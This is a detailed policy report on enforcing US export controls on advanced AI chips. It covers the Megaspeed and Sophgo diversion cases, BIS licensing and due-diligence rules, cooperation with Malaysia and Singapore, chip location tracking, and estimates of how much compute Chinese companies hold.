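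Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Republican senator Pete Ricketts complaining that Commerce had not explained "why this took so long". Nvidia had stopped its own sales, at least officially, 17 months earlier.

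Nvidia's account has changed since 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang (not related to Alice Huang), said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that it had blocked sales after being prevented from carrying out some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a personal relationship with Alice Huang. This matters for the controls because the government was relying on Nvidia to vet the company she ran.

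### What C4ADS found

The nonprofit C4ADS traces illicit trade through public records and gets most of its funding from the US government. It searched Chinese contracts, trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026) describes three routes.

| Route | Period | What C4ADS counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese universities and institutes buying through small resellers | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million |
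| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million |
| Companies with opaque owners | 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion of imports by one group, Megaspeed |

These sums measure different things. The $4.6 billion is what Megaspeed brought into Southeast Asia, and C4ADS does not claim that it went on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* counts the whole sum as hardware moving to China, and so presents a question about ownership as a smuggling total. C4ADS's evidence on shell companies comes from a single group. C4ADS traced the same changes of owner and called the present ownership "unresolved". It suspects that Alice Huang kept some control, because a conference in 2025 introduced her as chairwoman.

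The shipments through third countries are better evidence of diversion, but they are less regular than C4ADS's phrase "consistent pattern" suggests. One Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, handled $8.7 million on one day in March 2025. If that is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up about two thirds of the total. Some records listed round values and no freight cost or weight, so the goods may not have been what the documents described.

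The university purchases are small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that buyers include the chips in large orders covering many products, which regional resellers without Nvidia's authorization fill. In one contract, a state institute bought four A100 chips for a "communications management platform". A seller abroad who checked only its direct customer would never see the institute's name. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, similarly bought two H200s from a local company for which Reuters could find no contact details, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*.

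C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, which is plausible because it counted only chips named in the documents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, so very little of it appears in public contracts. But 56 chips would be enough for the kind of narrow military project described earlier, and screening for billion-dollar buyers would miss them.

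### Sophgo's order at TSMC

A company can also design its own chip and pay a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, to produce it. The foundry then has to know who is behind the designer. The United States has barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip.

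TSMC traced the processor to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo said it had never had any business relationship with Huawei, directly or indirectly. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. No public document shows how the processors got from Sophgo to Huawei.

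In 2025 the think tank CSIS, citing government officials, put the quantity at more than two million dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go inside finished chips. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two of them and has about three quarters of an H100's TPP. Two million dies would make a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than IFP expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce in 2026.

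TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, and Sophgo was not on any list. But TSMC did not establish how powerful the finished chip would be or who would get it. Both answers depended largely on Sophgo, because a foundry may ship bare dies that someone else later packages with memory. Unlike an ordinary seller, though, TSMC had the chip's design as evidence, and it had made Huawei's first Ascend 910 a few years earlier.

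The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule makes foundries and packaging companies presume that a processor made with an advanced process is a 3A090.a chip, the category that includes the H100. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorized the designer and the designer vouches for the chip's performance. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. Counting transistors is a clever substitute for investigating a customer, because the count is the same whoever owns the designer.

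The January rule had a weakness when the designer claimed to be outside China, because it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing four months later. In November 2026 BIS fixed this by requiring a license, whatever the destination, for any such chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. It also removed two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are located, or have a parent, in China, the other countries of Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or the five newly controlled countries. Those designers now generally need approval, even for a small chip.

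These rules would have caught Sophgo, which never hid that it was Chinese. A front company in Europe with a concealed Chinese owner would be harder to catch, because the foundry must check both the designer's location and its ultimate parent, and only the location is easy to verify. But the front company would still have to qualify with BIS as a designer before it could order powerful chips, whereas a new company in most allied countries can buy finished chips simply by placing an order.

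### Better ways to find the owner

Public registers of owners would have helped somewhat with Megaspeed. Singapore's records gave reporters the parent's name, its director, and a registered address that turned out to house an interior design firm. Some governments also require companies to name the people who ultimately own or control them (their beneficial owners), and such an entry for Swiftdata would answer the main open question. But companies fill in these registers themselves, and a group willing to deceive a chip seller can also deceive a registrar. The registers may be most useful because a false entry is an offense under domestic law, which local authorities can prosecute without taking a position on US export law. Washington is in a poor position to ask other governments for more disclosure, since the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from reporting their owners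 to it.

Greater liability would make sellers try harder. Nvidia has about three dozen people working on trade compliance among 42,000 employees, and since 2022 it has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team, according to the New York Times report in The Business Times, *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Strict liability for everything that happens to a chip would go too far. Jensen Huang told senators that the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer", and a supplier has no contract with such a firm and no right to enter its building. A fairer rule would hold a seller liable unless it had traced the buyer's owners, visited the site, and repeated both whenever the buyer changed hands or placed another large order. Sellers should also have to help trace chips after they are diverted. Bloomberg identified the Shanghai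 rack as a Gigabyte product by typing its serial number into a warranty database, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. Giving BIS that name would cost a server maker almost nothing.

Rewards could bring in people who already know who is behind a buyer, such as a bookkeeper, a warehouse manager or a freight agent. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. For a penalty like Applied Materials' $252 million, that would be $25 million to $76 million. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* describes a separate server fraud case that began with an anonymous tip. It does not mention a reward, and the minister said the case was unrelated to US export controls. Rewards are cheap because the government pays only when it collects, but they work only if someone acts on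 the tip. In Megaspeed's case, BIS had seen the unopened boxes by September 2024 but did not reach a decision after that.

Approved-buyer lists let one office investigate buyers, and that office can demand documents that a seller cannot. The lists work only if officials investigate beyond what the application says. The Trump administration approved about two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, subject to a security review. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban*, The New York Times could find no clear physical presence at the listed address of one of these firms, New Matrix, and reported that its owners had ties to a fund that Washington had blacklisted in 2024.

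Private lists are even weaker. At least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese firms that Nvidia names as partners have won bids to supply buyers with ties to China's military, including universities on the Entity List, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026). The records don't show that every deal involved Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that companies are "always free to join" its partner network and that joining does not mean they receive products.

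An official list would be most useful for large orders. Few companies outside the United States buy more than 12 million TPP at a time, so BIS could visit each one and ask for its owners' names before the first shipment. Approval should lapse whenever the company is sold. Under that rule, Megaspeed's sale to Swiftdata would have prompted an inquiry in the same week that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a partner.

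## Enforcing the control in third countries

US investigators who suspect a company in California can get a warrant, copy its records and question its staff, but they have no such powers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The chips, customer contracts and shipping papers are all in Malaysia, where BIS officers can enter a building only if the government and the operator agree. Even a seller that checked its buyer carefully knows only what the buyer told it before delivery. To learn whether that information was true, and whether it still is a year later, BIS depends on exporters, about 25 officers stationed abroad, and governments that earn money from the data centers.

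### A license for five countries

BIS has the most influence over foreign buyers before the chips ship, because buyers will answer questions to get them. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a license since November 2026, which lets BIS question them at that stage. If an applicant won't name its owners, BIS can refuse the license, and it needs no foreign court to enforce the refusal. According to the National Law Review, officials weigh US security interests, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. An applicant can't control the last two. A careful university in Bangkok might wait longer because its government is slow to answer BIS, which would give the university a reason to complain to that government.

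Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, stay exempt as long as their suppliers file monthly reports. These are due by the first business day of the next month and must also name the final destination and any additional end users. BIS gives up little by exempting these buyers, since it can demand records from the US parent. The license requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so an exempt company needs a license to transfer its chips to a local firm. But the reports describe shipments and probably won't show who later rents the machines. A US cloud company in Johor can still serve Chinese customers up to the limit in section 744.24.

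The United Arab Emirates has its own license requirement, which is much easier to satisfy. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, a group of close US allies, but still required a license for advanced AI chips (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Emirati government agencies and companies on an approved list are exempt. Others must apply, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that officials start from a presumption of approval, whereas they judge a Malaysian buyer case by case. BIS justified the better treatment partly by the Emirates' own trade controls and the US export control officer stationed there. It also cited military ties and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, which have little to do with the risk of diversion.

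Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list, but they must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again. If that means moving their headquarters, they could presumably also buy chips in Malaysia or Brazil under the exemption there, regardless of who owns the companies. Approval does not override the headquarters test or the limit on rentals.

### Threats, and the response in Malaysia and Singapore

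In the Remote Access Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that "countries that tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, and a lower standing under US export rules. Foreign companies and people who take part in evasion may be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

These threats are easy to make, and a government with large exports to the United States has to take them seriously. They are also vague. Malaysian law does not forbid a data center to rent chips to a Chinese company, so it is unclear whether Malaysia "tolerates evasion" by leaving that law unchanged. Import restrictions on a whole country would be a huge response to a few dishonest importers, and a government may reasonably doubt that Washington would impose them. Threats against individual firms are easier to believe, because BIS lists companies every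 month or so and can do so without starting a trade dispute.

Malaysia has a lot to lose whether or not it enforces the controls, because Chinese customers are an important part of the demand for its data centers and the chips come from US companies. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By November 2026 it had approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating.

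Malaysia's first measure, in force since July 2025, regulates the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance US-origin AI chips under requirements added to the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Some reports date the measure to 2026, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) gives 2025. Malaysia acted under US pressure, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

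Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the next measure on November 12, 2026, four days before BIS released its rule. It is a new law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Johari said some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

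The Malaysian government shares the US interest in stopping the diversion of chips to China, which brings Malaysia a good deal of trouble and no investment. But when Chinese tenants rent chips that stay in Johor, the rentals bring in spending on electricity, land and jobs. Malaysia has therefore moved against diversion but has done much less about rentals, which matter at least as much to Washington.

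The disclosure law may not help much with rentals. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never had to disclose these details and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. In a "colocation" center, where the operator supplies the building and power and customers install their own machines, the operator may not know who uses the machines. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data center bill to Parliament in 2027, so Malaysia will probably not have a complete list of customers by BIS's February deadline for existing data centers.

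Counting chips will be hard too. Investigators could compare a data center's power use with its declared imports and visit if the two don't match. But they can't determine the number of chips from power use alone, because it also depends on the chip model, the cooling and how heavily customers use the machines. Serial numbers would settle the question, but Johari has not said whether operators must disclose them. The law will also cover only chips under US export controls, so a data center full of Huawei processors would have no chips to declare, which slightly favors Chinese suppliers.

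Singapore depends more on its reputation than on any one data center. About 6,000 US companies operate there, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, and its ministers bring up the rule of law when they discuss chips. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that two ministries said jointly that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls. But its authorities prosecute under Singapore's own laws, so they look for false statements made in Singapore. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud, alleging that they lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. Epoch AI estimates that the allegations against one of them involve about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million.

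Singapore can prosecute fraud without taking a position on US policy toward China, and fraud carries prison terms. But fraud requires deception, so the charge does not apply to a Singapore operator that openly rents chips to a Shanghai developer.

Singapore complains that Washington has been the less helpful partner. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested. It then asked for US help in checking the company's declarations about servers, and got very little information from Supermicro, the US server maker it believes was involved. Repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI produced little, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, acknowledged that law enforcement agencies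 may have reasons to hold information back. But some of the records that could have shown a false declaration in Singapore were in the United States, where US agents could have demanded them. It is inconsistent for the US to threaten governments for tolerating evasion while failing to answer one that was investigating it.

### Inspectors

Export control officers are BIS staff posted abroad who visit buyers and check that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS has 25 of these officers and wants more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. They cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. An officer who did nothing but visit Malaysia's operating data centers, at one a week, would need more than a year to visit them all.

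Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from the $235 million enacted for 2026. The largest item is $151.9 million for 290 more agents and the extra officers abroad, or about $460,000 for each added person. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the request would bring the agency to 1,077 positions. BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide planning in 2016.

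An inspection shows only which chips are in a building that day. An operator can borrow servers if it has a week's warning, or ship its servers out a month after a surprise visit. Epoch AI counts a $120 million order of 2,400 chips as diverted, even though its size triggered an inspection by Nvidia's own staff. Inspections are most useful where officers can return without notice and compare serial numbers with the seller's records. They need the host government's help to do this, which is the best argument for treating Malaysia and Singapore as partners.

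### Penalties

BIS can fine a foreign company, as Bosch's $36 million settlement in June 2026 showed. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of its shipments, and exceeded BIS's budget for the year. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic".

Both companies had a large US business to protect, which is why they paid. The arithmetic is different for a broker who buys servers for a value V and smuggles them into China. Epoch AI reports resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged, so the broker makes between 0.5V and V, less costs. Its middle guess is that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. If the maximum fine of 2V followed every time, then

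expected fine = 0.25 × 2V = 0.5V

which merely cancels the profit at the lower price and leaves half of it at the higher one. The real figure is lower, because Epoch counts cases that only journalists have uncovered, and a shell company can be empty before anyone sends it a bill. For a server maker with a margin of perhaps 10 percent, the same expected fine is five times what it earned on the sale. Fines therefore work well on manufacturers and badly on the firms they sell to.

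Prosecutors can do more than BIS when they can have a suspect arrested. The Justice Department has indicted several Supermicro employees, accusing them of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a pass-through company that sent many of the servers on to China. The charges are unproven. The threat of prison deters brokers whom a fine would not, but only if they travel to countries that will arrest them.

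Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). They probably would, but the goal of raising money could lead them to pursue the wrong cases. Fines are quickest to collect from solvent companies with records in the United States, while the buyers who hide their owners are abroad and may never pay.

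### Chips that report their location

A chip that reports its own location would spare an officer the trip. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the network. The chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

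greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Johor within 8 milliseconds is no more than 800 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Johor, so an answer from there takes at least 20 milliseconds. An operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer without extracting the chip's cryptographic key. The method is weak near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, and ordinary network delays can hide the two-millisecond difference between a chip in Hanoi and one across the border.

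Chipmakers appear to have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips abroad is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, to use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States. The software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

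The Chip Security Act would make a safeguard of this kind compulsory, but it was not yet law in early December. The Senate had included it and two other chip bills in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final text, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still have to pass that text, but they have passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

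The act lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which lists location signals as one option and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as another. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random to catch anyone and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Both objections are fair. If Commerce chose audits, the act would add little to the inspections BIS already does. The quoted text also applies to chips when someone exports or transfers them, so it seems to miss those already abroad.

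Location tracking would help against diversion. Daily signals would have shown within days whether the roughly 50,000 processors unaccounted for at Megaspeed were in storage or in China.

Location signals would have shown nothing wrong in most of the other cases. INF Tech's racks in Jakarta would have sent signals from Jakarta every day while engineers in Shanghai used them. If a Chinese group secretly owned a Malaysian data center, or bought one that already had chips, the signals would not change. Location data shows where a chip is, but not who owns it, who controls the owner or who is logged in. Matching each chip's serial number to its registered buyer would reveal only what the buyer had said about itself.

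### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Main cost | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for five countries | Delay and paperwork for buyers without a US parent | Owners and plans of new buyers, before shipment | Most other countries; chips already installed |
| Threats to governments | Nothing until used, then a trade dispute | Governments that export a lot to the United States | Rentals that are legal locally |
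| Inspections | $151.9 million requested for agents and officers | Chips in the building on the day | Later moves; remote users |
| Penalties | Long investigations, partly repaid by fines | Companies with assets in the United States | Shell companies and brokers abroad |
| Location signals | Engineering work for chipmakers, software for operators | Chips that have moved to a restricted country | Ownership, control and remote users |
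| Malaysia's permits and planned disclosure | Officials' time and some lost confidentiality | Re-exports and import totals | Tenants; chips outside US controls |

Licensing is the only one of these tools that requires a foreign buyer to tell an official who owns it before it gets the chips. It also burdens more honest buyers than the others do, so the arguments against broad controls are mainly about licensing.

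### Will buyers turn to Chinese chips?

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for tighter controls on US satellites in 1998 objects that controls on AI chips could help foreign competitors, as the satellite controls did. After Congress placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, foreign manufacturers developed a supply chain without American parts and advertised satellites free of US restrictions. He argues that customers who build on a rival's AI chips also adopt its software and are hard to win back. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

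The Huawei figures are weaker evidence than they look, because those chips went to customers in China, where Beijing itself was holding back American imports. They don't show any buyer in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo changing suppliers. The shortage of Chinese chips for export and BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend processors also make a quick switch less likely. Royce Tan, the analyst in Malaysia, expects delays to some projects but no lasting fall in demand for data centers there.

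The argument that China has too few chips to export will weaken with time. If all of Huawei's 572,000 chips were 910Cs, at three quarters of an H100 each, they would equal about 430,000 H100s, two thirds of what IFP expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce in 2026. Some were probably weaker models, but output on that scale could leave some chips for Southeast Asia within a few years. The satellite makers also took years to replace American parts.

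It also matters which buyers leave. The controls are meant to stop sales to data centers that plan to serve Chinese developers above the limit, and if such a data center buys Huawei chips instead, China cannot use those chips at home. The loss comes from buyers with no Chinese connection who give up on a slow application. BIS can lose fewer of these buyers by deciding quickly and by approving regular buyers in advance, as it does in the Emirates. But according to Mondaq, BIS's statement on its budget request includes no additional licensing support or guidance for exporters. The closest item is 38 engineers, who would divide their time between license determinations and testifying in criminal cases.

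## Measuring what gets through and what it changes

BIS knows how many chips it has licensed for China, Nvidia knows how many it has sold, and data center operators abroad know who pays them. If any agency has combined these records, it has not published the result. Outside researchers have made their own estimates from license files, satellite photographs, indictments and press interviews with smugglers. Their totals for late 2026 range from 4.6 million to perhaps 6 million H100-equivalents.

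### The account by route

In the table, "counted" figures come from official records, "estimated" figures are calculated from partial evidence, and "alleged" figures are claims by prosecutors, reporters or unnamed sources.

| Route to Chinese companies | Period | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales | 2024 to April 2025 | about 220,000 | Estimated from sales |
| Licenses for H200 and MI325X chips | December 2025 to May 2026 | about 880,000 | Counted, but approvals only |
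| H200 deliveries | Nvidia's third quarter of 2026 | perhaps 80,000 | Estimated from revenue |
| Huawei's production | 2026 | 235,000 to 606,000 | Estimated |
| Purchases by foreign subsidiaries | May 2025 to May 2026 | about 680,000, if 300,000 B200s | Alleged by one source |
| Rentals abroad | In use in late 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 million | Estimated |
| Smuggling, known cases | Through 2025 | almost 300,000 | Alleged |
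| Smuggling, total | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Estimated |

Adding up the rows would give a wrong total, because they cover different periods and some chips belong in two rows. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary bought a server that engineers in Shenzhen now use, one researcher may count it as a purchase and another as a rental. Megaspeed rented out some of the chips it imported, and others have gone missing.

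ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the lower total, IFP's estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents now, and IFP's forecast of 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips supplying about 65 percent. Rentals make up nearly a quarter of the present supply and smuggled chips a fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. That leaves roughly 2.6 million for legal imports and Chinese chips together.

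ChinaTalk's figures imply the higher total. It puts rentals at a fifth of China's total supply and counts 1.2 million H100-equivalents in rented clusters fit for frontier training. If those clusters account for all the rentals, the total supply is about six million H100-equivalents.

In April 2026 ChinaTalk had arrived at less than half of that by two methods. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rentals, which came to about 2.7 million. A colleague then worked backward from demand, as ChinaTalk explains. Chatbots, video generators, surveillance systems and the like would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users work at perhaps 55 percent of capacity, so that takes 431,000 of them, and training adds 128,000. If only a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment, then

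(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match offers limited reassurance because the author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million at 10 percent to 1.9 million at 30 percent. The change since April is also hard to interpret because ChinaTalk has since built a new model. Some of the growth is real, but the change does not show that the total doubled in seven months.

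### Approvals and deliveries

The best official data are the BIS license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December and May, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). By May 11, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips. Tencent got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and their 272,000 chips are 31 percent of the approved total. In January, the Institute for Progress had estimated that the new licensing policy could allow exports of up to one million chips, about four times what China could make that year. BIS approved most of that number within four months.

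An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same TPP. If every approved chip had arrived, the licenses would have added as much compute as the middle estimates for all smuggling through 2025, but few did. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had clearance by May but none had received a chip, and that in July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

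Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the third quarter would pay for roughly 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, about a tenth of the number approved. This does not fit the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would have sold for only $4,000 each if they made up all of that revenue. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in another quarter, it had not yet sold most of the chips, or the count is too high.

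Beijing did more than Washington to keep these chips out, so the low deliveries are weak evidence of how well the US control works. Beijing could increase deliveries at any time by releasing the stock in Hong Kong.

The H20 is the other large legal sale. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US restriction of April 2025, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, far more than buyers would pay for arithmetic speed alone. They were paying for the chip's memory, so China has more capacity to run models for users than these totals suggest.

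### Huawei's output

Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee IFP's forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while US firms would make 6.89 million. A B300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, so the forecast for Huawei is equivalent to 235,000 to 606,000 H100s. Even the top of this range may be too low, since Huawei may have shipped about 430,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year alone.

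Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than processor production does. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make millions of Ascend processor dies a month with less than half of its advanced capacity. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly), and China makes very little of it. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, can use only a fifth of its output of one older type of this memory.

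In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still reach only about 11 percent. Huawei's output can grow quickly in these forecasts and still fall relative to Nvidia's, which grows faster.

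Part of Huawei's supply came from abroad. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company, more than the CSIS estimate of two million dies. Huawei has been building processors from that stock. Once it runs out, Huawei's output will better show what China can make alone.

Satellite photographs offer a check on some of these numbers. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and that its computers use 170 megawatts. Epoch counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat they could remove, and from that how much electricity the computers use. It checked the power estimate against the substation and backup generators. Epoch estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales, and Xataka's *China tiene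 la energía, pero no los chips* gives that mix as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about as much compute as Chinese companies rent abroad in total. The gap exists because Huawei has fewer chips to install, and electricity does not explain it. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Huawei's, which accounts for only part of a 14-fold difference.

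This comparison covers only two sites, though, and Horinger holds under 2 percent of IFP's total for China. Chinese companies have spread their chips across many owners and places, which matters for training one very large model but much less for running many small ones.

### Chips in other countries

Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. Tracked capacity in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents from January to October 2026. These figures are estimates of the compute in the buildings. ChinaTalk describes the tenants as "likely Chinese", and nobody outside the operators knows how much compute each tenant uses.

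*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* identifies these rentals as the largest gap in the data. Researchers have a fair idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but cloud providers do not publish what Chinese customers rent and, as far as the paper's author knows, do not tell the US government either. IFP, which was arguing for tighter rules at the time, forecast that rentals would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That forecast is a useful baseline for measuring the effect of the Remote Access Rule.

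The only estimate of how many chips foreign subsidiaries bought in the gap year is still one unnamed source's "hundreds of thousands". House records give a firmer figure for chips requested. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba sought 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned all the applications without action. Those chips would provide nearly as much compute as China's entire rented supply. The requests appear to predate the May 2026 guidance, so at least some sellers or buyers already thought a foreign subsidiary needed a license.

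### Smuggling, estimated twice

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimated the total in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then find a buyer in China.

The diversion method starts with public allegations. Epoch lists a dozen cases, ranging from six chips moved by a student to the servers in the Supermicro indictment, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that total, with about 141,000 from Supermicro and about 111,000 from the chips missing at Megaspeed. Both figures are uncertain. The indictment states explicitly only that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, although other passages imply at least half did, and the missing Megaspeed chips may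 be in a warehouse.

Epoch then corrects the list in both directions. It assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate and that about 25 percent of diversion comes to light, a rate it took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Applying just those two numbers gives

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Epoch also discounts individual cases, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and allowing for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China. This lowers the median estimate to about 530,000. The weak point is the detection rate, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The total at 10 percent is eight times the total at 80 percent.

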